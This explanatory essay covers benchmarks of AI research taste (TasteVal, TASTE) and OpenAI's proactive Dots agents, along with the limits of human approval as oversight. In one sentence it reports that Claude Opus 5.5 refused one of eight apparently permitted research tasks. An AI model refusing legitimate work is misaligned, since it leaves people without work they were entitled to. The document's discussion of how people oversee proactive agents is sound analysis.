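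Models have become very good at choosing steps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, including some on choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. At least two of the 24 recruited human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was used for comparison.

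They measured efficiency by how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score, which they set at the final score of whichever side did worse:

$$M = \frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, then $M = 2$. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gave almost the same result. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

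People had already chosen the problems and decided how to score them. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building the eight tasks took an average of 30 hours each. They had to find tasks with a reliable score that was quick to calculate and hard to cheat. Their definition of research taste includes choosing worthwhile problems, but they acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure that part.

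In a second experiment, the researchers removed some of that help by withholding the scoring method on four tasks and telling the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

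Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on the resulting tests were often poor predictors of the hidden score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Designing a test is part of problem formulation, so models can already do some of this work. But people had chosen the standard that the models were trying to recover, and the researchers could judge the models' guesses because they knew that standard.

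The best experts were still better than the models at judging whether an improvement was real. They measured early on how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment. The two groups differed less clearly in originality. None of the experts' submissions contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified.

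Choosing the problem is harder to test because there may be no score to compare with. To test it, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 generate proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers then rated. The resulting benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the better one in each pair. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort setting, picked the same answer as the benchmark 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

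In TASTE, a model wrote the candidate problems and people decided what made one better than another. Their preferences are a proxy for the value of the research, since nobody had carried out all the proposals. A model that reached 77 percent would predict those preferences about as well as another researcher, but both could still be wrong about which research matters.

### Agents that act before anyone asks

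Personal agents are starting to choose which everyday problems to work on. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026) describes Dots as always-on agents that can work on their own. OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus on December 2. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, one agent detects an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

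The user hasn't asked about the bill or the television, so the agent chooses the problem as well as the steps, within limits that people have set. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can give an agent a goal and context, choose what it may do on its own, and review its work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that they can write custom rules and that a separate check takes place before the agent acts. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that the research Dots do without a request is read-only, so at that stage an agent can look through connected apps for a problem but can't change anything in them.

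OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants customers to do less of this work. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees proactive AI as the next big phase*, he imagines a company that connects an agent to all its information and expects useful results without having to understand what the agent can do. Staff would then spend less time defining tasks and more time approving the agent's suggestions.

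Approving a suggestion is easier than thinking of one, but the person approving it may not examine how success is measured. In the internet example, a better deal means a cheaper one. Someone who makes video calls all day may prefer the more expensive connection, but may not think to object unless the agent mentions that the cheaper one is slower.

Approval also covers only the problems that the agent raises. If it reports the cheaper television but misses an insurance policy about to lapse, the user has no proposal about the policy to approve or reject. To catch the omission, the user would have to check the policy's renewal date, the kind of chore people hope to give to an agent.
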